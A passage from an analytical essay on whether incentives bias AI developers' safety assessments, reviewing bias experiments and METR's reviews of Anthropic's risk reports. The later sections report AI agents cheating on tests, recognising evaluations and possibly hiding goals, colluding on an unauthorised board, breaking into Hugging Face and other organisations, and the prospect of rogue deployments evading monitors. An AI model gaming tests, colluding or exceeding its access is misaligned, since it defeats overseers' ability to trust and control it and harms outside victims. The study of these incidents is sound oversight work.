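| Self-interested critic warns | 50% | 90% | 31% |

All these rates are invented, and the two sides disagree about the real ones. Sacks thinks that Anthropic would warn almost regardless of the danger, while Alexander thinks its leaders warn because they see danger. Nobody can settle the matter by counting past catastrophes, because none has happened.

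The self-interested critic's warning still raises the estimated chance of danger from 20% to 31%. If the critic warned equally often about safe and unsafe systems, the warning would provide no information and the estimate would stay at 20%. A listener can therefore discount a warning because the critic has something to sell, but shouldn't conclude from it that the system is safe.

People are most informative when they speak against their interests. The conflicted judge refuses to approve only 12 systems, eight of them unsafe, so a refusal raises the chance of danger to 67%, as much as the disinterested critic's warning does. The self-interested critic stays silent about 42 systems, two of them unsafe, so silence lowers the chance to about 5%. OpenAI's head of safety systems spoke against her employer's commercial interest when she faulted GPT-6.1 Astra, so her statement deserves a lot of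 weight. A safety charity's statement that a model was harmless would deserve a lot of weight for the same reason.

A developer's general warnings about the future of AI are harder to weigh, because people disagree about whether such warnings help or hurt its business. They should count for nearly as much as a disinterested critic's if they frighten customers and bring unwelcome rules, but for much less if they attract buyers and keep out rivals.

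Several weak warnings can add up if they are independent. Each warning from a self-interested critic multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Two independent warnings would raise the probability of danger from 20% to 45%, and three would raise it to 59%. If three charities share a donor and repeat the same analysis, the probability should stay near 31%, the figure for a single warning. The same applies to three reassuring executives whose companies all need to raise money.

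Motives matter much less when listeners can check the evidence themselves. Nobody has to trust OpenAI's motives to believe that its agents broke into Hugging Face, because Hugging Face reported the break-in first. The Blaze is suspicious of Coxon's fame and connections, but it accepts that neither can settle the policy question and that the case for restricting AI "must stand on evidence".

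## Do incentives change what people sincerely believe?

People who exaggerate for money may still know the truth. To test whether an interest also changes what they privately believe, experimenters usually assign it at random, so that nobody can pick the side they already favoured. They usually also pay for accurate private answers, so that lying costs money.

### A motorcycle accident in Texas

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of law and public policy students 27 pages of testimony from a real lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had the same papers. Before negotiating, each privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, and earned $1 if the guess was within $5,000 of the actual award, $30,560. The pair then had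 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and paid legal fees for every five minutes that passed without an agreement.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports a series of experiments with this case in which participants playing the plaintiff made guesses that were, on average, almost twice those of participants playing the defendant. Since roles were assigned at random, the two groups' average guesses should have been the same.

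Pairs whose guesses were far apart also settled less often. Biased beliefs might not have caused the failures, though, because stubborn people might both guess high and bargain hard. So in the 1995 experiment the researchers varied when students learned their role. Some learned it before reading the papers, and others just before negotiating, after they had read the papers and made their guesses. Both groups bargained with the same money at stake, but only the first had read the evidence knowing which side they were on. In that group 28% of pairs failed to settle, against 6% in the other, and the guesses were further apart too. The design relies on the idea that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*).

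Staff at an AI developer are like the first group, because they know whose model they are testing before they see any results. Setting a danger threshold in advance brings them closer to the second group, but only if nobody reinterprets the threshold after seeing the scores.

The students were playing for a few dollars in an unfamiliar kind of dispute, and the effect may be smaller than it first appeared. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Students who learned their role early were again less likely to settle, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect of timing. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, partly because the way students weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole drop in settlements. The size of the bias remains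 uncertain, though its direction is fairly well established.

### Auditors and advisers

Professional auditors have a duty to be impartial and more practice at it than students. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for a potential investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but not by enough to rule out chance.

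These auditors had reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. The effect in ordinary work may therefore be larger than eight percentage points. On the other hand, the client was imaginary, and no one's job depended on the answer.

In the second experiment, which used real money, the researchers put 112 volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each, to negotiate the sale of a company. After advising their clients, the advisers valued the company again in a private report to the experimenter. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the value chosen by eight professors of accounting and finance. The professors chose $14 million. On average, the sellers' advisers put the value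 at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers put it at $9.8 million.

The advisers' pay arrangements had no detectable effect on these private figures. Some advisers received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. Even those on the fixed fee favoured their client, though they gained nothing by doing so. Moore and his co-authors conclude that being answerable to a client affected private beliefs more than money did.

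That is more than the experiment can support. It had only 56 advisers, about nine in each of six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The sums were also tiny, so we can learn little from them about an employee with $4 million in shares. The result for the fixed-fee advisers is more useful. It suggests that reviewers could still be biased after a developer took away their shares, because they would still work for the company.

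A third experiment, in which all the advisers received a fixed fee, tested how well they knew their own bias. The sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their valuations by $1.1 million, but their valuations were $2.4 million above the professors'. The buyers' advisers thought their valuations were $0.6 million too low, but they were actually $2.6 million too low. When the researchers offered a bet on coming within $1.5 million of the right figure, 57% of advisers took it, though only 25% of all the valuations were that close.

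People can become biased even when nobody pays them. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 students at two leading American law schools who argued a real insider-trading case in class. Each student represented the government or the defendant, or sat as a judge. In an anonymous survey afterwards, over half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with less than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers, with the judges in between. In most of the classes, the students had known their side for 40 minutes or less.

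The participants answered after the exercise was over, when they had nothing left to win, so Spamann calls the effect "role-induced bias" rather than "motivated reasoning". People who have just built a case for one side may simply find its arguments easier to remember and more coherent. Similarly, writing a Safeguards Report might persuade an OpenAI employee that a model's protections work, whether or not the employee owns shares.

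### Paying more for the right answer

A bonus of $1 or $3 may be too small to make anyone think harder. The economist Guy Mayraz tested this in a working paper, *Wishful Thinking* (2011). He showed people charts of past prices and asked them to predict a later price. Those he called farmers earned more if the price turned out high, and those he called bakers earned more if it turned out low. Everyone could also earn a bonus for an accurate prediction.

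The farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers. A cautious farmer had a reason to predict low prices instead, because the accuracy bonus would then come when the harvest sold badly. Paying more for accuracy didn't shrink the bias, but the bias was smaller on charts that left people less uncertain.

The farmers had no client to please, so a financial stake was enough to shift their forecasts. This is another reason to think money may have mattered in Moore's experiment. But Mayraz could vary the bonus only as much as a laboratory budget allowed. The gap between the reward for a correct forecast and the reward for a successful release is far larger at an AI developer than in the laboratory.

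Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, offered a larger sum, €100, for correctly predicting the verdict in a criminal case. Their volunteers, who weren't lawyers, first took the part of an intern for the prosecution or the defence. The offer didn't reduce their bias, according to Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*.

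Not every experiment finds wishful thinking. In one that the economist Kai Barron reported in 2021, participants stood to earn more if one of two possible outcomes had occurred, and they received clues of known reliability about which one had. They gave good and bad news about equal weight. Mayraz's result may differ because participants were interpreting a price chart, which leaves much more room for interpretation than a clue that is right a known share of the time. If so, a developer's staff should be fairly reliable about whether a model solved a particular hacking task, but less reliable about whether the results as a whole mean that the model is safe.

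### Reminders and lists of weaknesses

Telling people to be neutral does very little to reduce their bias. Spamann showed half the students in two of his classes a message saying that they had been advocates and should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer". Their predictions were as biased as the other students'. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had earlier tried explaining the bias to students before they negotiated. This made no difference, because the students expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune.

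Giving people a specific task worked better. In a 1997 experiment, 98 business students took part in the motorcycle case in pairs, and half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before guessing the award.

| | No list | Listed their weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

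The remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance. The exercise seems to work because it makes people look at evidence they would otherwise skip, and it takes almost no effort. A developer could ask everyone who recommends a release to write down the best reasons against it before giving a verdict.

The exercise might not work as well on people with more at stake. Stark and Milyavsky describe a failed attempt to repeat it with practising lawyers and their real cases. The researchers who made that attempt suggested that people resist the exercise more when they care about the outcome.

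In their own test of 468 students from 12 American law schools, Stark and Milyavsky found that listing weaknesses made the students' predictions of the court's decision less biased, even among those who most disliked ambiguity and had the strongest bias to begin with. It didn't correct their views of what a fair settlement would be. Deciding that a model is safe enough involves both kinds of judgement, a prediction of what the model might do and a view of how much risk is acceptable. This evidence suggests that the view of acceptable risk would be harder to correct.

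Years of practice may not help either. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of 2,000 civil trials in California that compared each verdict with the last offer a party had refused. Plaintiffs did worse at trial than the offer in 61% of cases, by $43,100 on average. Defendants did worse in only 24%, but by $1.14 million on average. Experienced lawyers made such errors as often as others. However, the study covered only disputes that reached trial, where somebody was likely to have been too optimistic, because lawyers who judged their cases well would mostly have settled.

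### Power and advice

A senior executive usually makes the final decision at an AI developer, and may judge differently from the staff below. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), by See, Morrison, Rothman and Soll, reports four studies of how power affects judgement. In the first, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their colleagues rated how readily they took advice. Colleagues rated the more powerful professionals as less ready to take advice. That could be only because stubborn people get promoted, so in two later experiments the researchers manipulated participants' power. Participants with more power relied more on their own first estimates, apparently because they felt more confident. In the last experiment, their final answers were also less accurate.

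Executives lose accuracy when they give too little weight to an adviser's view. Suppose an executive and an adviser each estimate a risk, with independent errors that are typically 10 percentage points. The average of their estimates has a typical error of about 7 points. If the executive gives 90% of the weight to their own view, the typical error is √(0.9² + 0.1²) × 10, or about 9 points, so employing the adviser has reduced the company's error by only about 1 point.

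Feeling powerful briefly in an experiment is very different from running a company for ten years. Executives may have earned their confidence by being right, in which case it makes sense for them to give their own view more weight. They also have advisers whose job is to contradict them when necessary. Still, the effect doesn't depend on shares or pay, so an executive who owned none of the company could have the same problem.

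### Knowing about a bias and admitting to it

Kunda argued that people keep an illusion of objectivity, and Moore's advisers had at least a partial one. But Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that some participants held beliefs they considered morally good while admitting that the evidence for them was thin. They asked 122 people, and then another 225, about their beliefs on questions such as whether God exists or whether people have free will. Participants reported how strongly they held each belief, how much evidence they had and how morally good it was to hold it.

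In three further studies, the researchers prompted people to reason in a morally biased way. The participants noticed that moral concerns had affected their judgement but still rated their reasoning as ideal. They were no more inclined to see this bias in others than in themselves. In the last study, participants approved of requiring more evidence for a belief that would be morally risky to accept.

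The participants were online volunteers giving opinions on religion and similar subjects, and none of them had to sign off a product. The paper also predicted that people would reject purely practical reasons for belief, such as personal benefit. An employee is therefore unlikely to think, "I believe this model is safe because I own shares." But the same employee might feel justified in giving the company the benefit of the doubt because its mission is good. Another might consider it morally risky to call any model safe, and demand too much evidence. In either case, pointing out the bias wouldn't help, because the person already knows about it and approves.

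Disclosing a conflict of interest to others can make advice worse, though it seems a more promising remedy. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed this in an experiment where volunteers guessed the value of jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate and others when it was high, and only some of the guessers were told how their adviser was paid.

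Advisers who gained when others guessed high suggested higher values than advisers paid for accuracy. They suggested even higher values when their conflict of interest was disclosed. They may have expected the guessers to discount the advice, or felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned. The guessers did discount the advice, but not by enough, and they made worse estimates than guessers who didn't know about the conflict.

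The advisers and guessers were strangers who would never meet again. A professional with a reputation to protect may react differently. Sunita Sah found in 2019 that disclosure made advisers less biased when it reminded them of a duty to put clients first. Even so, if a system card disclosed its authors' shares, readers would, like the guessers, know that they should discount the verdict but not by how much.

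### Sponsored drug trials

Most field evidence compares people who have a conflict of interest with people who don't, because researchers can seldom assign conflicts at random in working life. An experiment with pollution auditors in India is an exception. Medicine has more of this evidence than any other field. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

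None of this requires a biased belief. Suppose a company and a university each run 100 trials and each get 50 favourable results. If the university publishes everything, half of its published trials are favourable. If the company publishes its 50 successes but only 29 of its failures, 63% of its published trials are favourable. That share is 27% higher than the university's, the same as the figure in the review, yet everyone at the company may know exactly how well the drugs work. The company could get a similar result by testing its drug against a weak dose of a competitor's or, without any dishonesty, by paying for large trials only when early tests went well.

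Poor laboratory practice is an unlikely explanation, because the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks and better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, which suggests that some authors interpreted the results generously. They may have done so to please the sponsor, not because they believed that interpretation.

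A developer also chooses which tests to run on its model and which results to publish, so an outsider can't conclude that its staff are deceiving themselves just because its published results look better than independent ones.

### AI researchers

There is little direct evidence on whether people who work for AI developers see the risks differently from people who don't. The survey of conference researchers mentioned earlier is not enough to settle the question, because most respondents were academics.

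Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Some worked at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and others at universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities.

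Academics were more dismissive of this scenario than company staff, the opposite of what we would expect if self-interest simply made people play down danger. But explosive growth could also make the companies enormously valuable, so their staff may find the scenario flattering as well as frightening. Company researchers also see new models first, so they might just have known more. The academics have a reason to hope that progress doesn't depend on computers that only companies can afford. The interviews aren't enough to decide between these explanations, because they covered only 25 hand-picked people and one author, Krueger, wants an indefinite moratorium.

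A larger survey would have the same difficulty if it asked each person only once. In Spamann's experiment, a gap between the two sides had to be bias because the sides were assigned at random. Researchers are not assigned to OpenAI at random, so a gap between their views and those of other researchers could have other causes.

### Separating incentive from selection

Asking the same people twice would help. Suppose developers offer jobs to several hundred researchers, who privately estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe before they decide, and again a year later. Their average answers might be:

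| | Before deciding | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Took the job | 8% | 5% |
| Turned it down | 12% | 11% |

A survey in the second year would show a gap of six percentage points between those who joined and those who stayed outside. Four of these points existed before anyone started work, so they are a selection effect. Over the year, those who stayed outside became one point less worried, perhaps because of public news, and those who joined became three points less worried. If the two groups would otherwise have changed their minds at the same rate, the remaining two points come from something that happened to the people who joined.

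New employees may also become less worried because they see reassuring test results that outsiders don't. Changes in what people own are better evidence about the effect of incentives, because selling most of their shares doesn't change what employees know about the models. Most of Anthropic's employees will be able to sell that much when the lock-up ends. Researchers could survey their beliefs now and repeat the survey some months after the sale, then compare those who sold a lot with those who sold little.

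Even this would be hard to interpret. Employees who are becoming worried may sell first, which would make it look as if selling had caused the worry. If nobody's beliefs changed after selling, the shares could still have biased them, since the students in Spamann's study stayed biased after their role had ended. Vesting dates are less useful than they seem, because employees know them years ahead and may already think like owners before their shares vest.

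A developer could test this more cleanly with an experiment on its own reviewers. It could take an old model's test results, remove anything that identifies the model, and ask the reviewers to judge whether it had crossed a danger threshold. It would tell a random half of them that the model was the company's own and the rest that it was a rival's. Neither selection nor inside knowledge could then explain a more lenient verdict from those who were told it was the company's own. The company could also copy the 1995 experiment and tell some reviewers whose model it was only after they had given their verdict.

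This would measure the combined effect of loyalty and ownership. It wouldn't show whether the company had hired people who are too relaxed about every model, whoever built it. To find that out, the company would have to give the same file to people who had turned down a job there.

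## How developers' safety assessments have fared when checked

Outsiders can also test developers' judgement by reviewing their published safety assessments. Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic, because it has repeatedly let METR examine its reasoning. Its mistakes are therefore easier to find than its rivals', so a long list of them doesn't mean that Anthropic's judgement is worse. METR takes no payment for this work, but it depends on developers for access to their models.

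### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed AI R&D-4, a capability threshold in its safety framework. A model crosses the threshold if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic worried that such a model could speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk would stop working.

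Anthropic had built tests to rule this out, but the model did too well on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes one test in which the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster, and the model made it 427 times faster using experimental supporting software. On a set of small research tasks, the model scored 0.612, but only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out its having reached the threshold. It still failed some tests, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, but Anthropic concluded that most of the tests could no longer settle the question.

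Instead, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools and supporting software. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. According to the system card, all five either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

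The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that the survey asked the wrong question. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16, but nobody would say a 40% chance had been ruled out. He also suspected that the follow-up had reminded people how important it was not to say yes. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to advanced AI development, called the reliance on a survey "crazy". He thought Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development.

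A follow-up like this can mislead even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose six of the 16 believe the model could replace a researcher and ten don't. Two of the six and one of the ten tick the wrong box, so the survey shows five positive answers. If the company contacts only those five, it corrects the one mistaken "yes" and is left with four. The correction is accurate, but it moves the count further from the true figure of six, because nobody asked the 11 who said no whether they had made a mistake.

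But Anthropic had little to gain from concluding that the model was below the threshold. For a model above it, the company's policy required a certain level of security, which it already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic prepared that case anyway because it wasn't sure of its conclusion. It also admitted that its argument was weaker than for any previous model and that the next few models would probably cross the threshold.

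### METR accepts the answer but not the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, used the survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR examined the argument in March and April and wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In the original review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. If METR had seen only Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

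Many of METR's criticisms concerned the survey's wording. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which covered 0 to 50%. The survey's introduction said that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and the key question came under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". In its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR explains that these phrases might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five staff members it contacted, but METR had only summaries of those conversations.

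METR also found two mistakes in how Anthropic reported the results. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them as a no. The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the supporting software, but the report left out that word, which made it look as if staff had ruled out more than they had. METR removed both points from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to fix them, but it recommends reading the original.

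Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because progress could become dangerously fast without a model taking over anyone's whole job. AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction of research.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence that emerged after the release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields, and months of public use had produced no credible report of it doing so. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't have those months of experience when it released the model, and evidence from public use would have come too late if the model had been dangerous.

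### Could the model be hiding something?

METR came to similar conclusions about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. For example, a model might do poor work on safety research or leave hidden flaws in code.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long and complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR accepted the first claim and mostly accepted the other two. It thought the model could be reasoning in harmful ways without writing the reasoning out, and that Anthropic's checks might not catch this. METR considered this unlikely and agreed that the overall risk was very low.

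The review also improved Anthropic's report. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic's revisions, the final review listed three significant problems and nine minor ones.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But it was unsure about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. METR expected models to recognise many of the artificial situations in these tests. A model that recognises a test may behave well because of it, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would act elsewhere. METR had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in more than 10% of its attempts at a set of long programming tasks, and wondered what else Anthropic had missed.

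This doubt affected three of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic had considered, because its arguments about those three relied on the same tests. METR also objected that the main evidence for the limits of the model's abilities was again the survey of 16 employees, which it didn't trust to detect new and worrying abilities. As with automated research, METR would have been less confident without several weeks of public use in which nothing serious had gone wrong.

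### People misjudge how much AI helps them

METR had a particular reason to distrust the survey. In July 2025 it had published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed the reduction had been 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI.

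METR paid the programmers by the hour whatever the result, so money doesn't explain their mistake. People seem to find it hard to tell whether a tool saves them time, even right after using it. Anthropic's staff faced a harder question because they had to predict what a model could do after three months of improvements.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, and the slowdown may not apply to later ones. METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, but many programmers kept out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, which created a selection effect. The new results suggested a speed-up, but METR didn't consider them reliable. It later surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt that the gain was so large.

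Anthropic's staff have reported much bigger gains. In the survey on Opus 4.6, they estimated that their productivity had increased by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. By the autumn, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR took this figure from interviews and informal polls. It also found from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

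Both figures could be right because they measure different things, though the staff may have exaggerated. Suppose that 52% of the work of developing a model becomes 12 times faster, and the remaining 48%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. Development then takes 0.48 + 0.52 ÷ 12, or about 0.52, of the original time, which makes it about 1.9 times as fast. Judging the pace of progress from the staff's estimates therefore requires knowing how much of the work AI doesn't speed up.

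### A new threshold, and an uncertain crossing

In its later assessments, Anthropic considers whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, which is a better question than whether a model could replace a junior researcher. A model can cross this threshold without taking over anyone's whole job.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, though ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) judged that it did so with "noticeably less conviction" than in February. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic estimated in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before, and in the card for Haiku, a smaller model, that it was about 1.7 times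 as fast.

METR then spent 11 weeks studying the question with unusually good access to Anthropic's data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models had posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic uses as an early warning.

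Anthropic's next two statements seemed to contradict each other. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it told prospective investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the card was about one model and the filing was about the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

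METR's report may have prompted the announcement, which came five days later. But Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so it might have reached the same conclusion without the report. Its lawyers also had a strong reason to get the statement right, because misleading investors in a prospectus can lead to expensive lawsuits.

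Other researchers can't easily check METR's work, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this is a drawback, but argues that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, including those that differed from Anthropic's.

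### A warning in May and a break-in in July

METR has also assessed several developers together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, as well as private information about how they used and monitored AI.

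METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small deployment but couldn't make it hard to find and shut down, partly because they would have struggled to disable or fool the systems that monitored them. METR expected this protection to weaken substantially within months as models improved.

The report was also less reassuring about Opus 4.6 than Anthropic's system card, which had called the model well aligned, with a low overall rate of misbehaviour. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a programming task on which the model tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once METR had made the task hard enough. This was the extreme case, so it doesn't refute the system card's claim about overall behaviour, but it suggests that a low average can hide frequent misbehaviour on difficult tasks.

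In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. METR and Redwood Research later investigated, and METR found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 agents joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

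The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The outside investigation came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

OpenAI's agents were working together on something the company hadn't permitted and didn't know about. The incident doesn't quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, but METR's warning in May was nearly right. OpenAI's belief that its agents were isolated was wrong.

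In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites that summer. It had also been slow to discover that they had gained access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. A developer can't include an incident in its safety assessment until it knows about it, so slow detection makes every assessment in the meantime too reassuring.

### Anthropic corrects its own reports

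On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest break-ins happened in April, about three months before the disclosure. In February Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as very low. In August it raised the rating to low, citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in hacking tests.

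Anthropic still thought its original arguments probably supported "very low", but it raised the rating because it was less certain of them. Senior people disagreed about whether to raise it. This is some evidence against bias, because the company chose the less flattering of two ratings it could have defended.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that the break-ins took place in test environments run by other organisations. It announces rules for those organisations and an extension of monitoring to most of Anthropic's internal use of AI agents. In March, METR had recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its staff's use of its coding agent, instead of 10%.

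The August report also revealed a failure unrelated to how models behave. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Many of the firms that supplied these contractors couldn't have screened out even relatively unskilled people who wanted to do harm.

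The gap had existed for about nine months when Anthropic published its first risk report in February. The report did not treat these platforms as a possible source of danger. In August Anthropic corrected its rating of the risk that its models had posed in February from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, raising it from very low to low.

Anthropic then used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search everything the contractors had typed. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests, leaving 62. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clear misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world danger. But after discovering it, the company raised its estimate of the chance that it had similar faults it didn't know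 about.

An outsider found a separate problem on the same platforms. After a tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to its models. For about two weeks this included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public. Anthropic cut off access to Mythos Preview within 90 minutes of learning about it, and found no theft of customer data or models. The quick response counts in its favour, but the contractors had had access for several weeks before anyone told the company.

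### Bias or poor measurement?

The table sets the developers' conclusions beside the later checks. Anthropic made the last two checks itself.

| What the developer assessed | Its conclusion | Who checked it, and when | Did they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low risk | METR, October 2025 | Yes, with doubts about two of the three main claims |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible risk | METR, March 2026 | Yes, but unsure whether the model could hide dangerous goals |
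| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low risk | METR, April 2026 | Yes, but the evidence was inadequate |
| Automated research by Anthropic's models of July 2026 | Low risk, threshold not crossed | METR, November 2026 | Yes on the risk, but the models may have crossed the threshold |
| Known chemical and biological weapons, February 2026 | Very low risk | Anthropic, August 2026 | No, the risk was low |
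| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low risk in February 2026 | Anthropic, August 2026 | Raised to low because of greater uncertainty |

METR checked four of Anthropic's conclusions about overall risk and accepted all of them, but found weaknesses in the reasoning each time. The models were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so even a careless assessor would have been right to call the risk low. METR's agreement therefore gives Anthropic less support than it appears to, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic's methods would detect a dangerous model.

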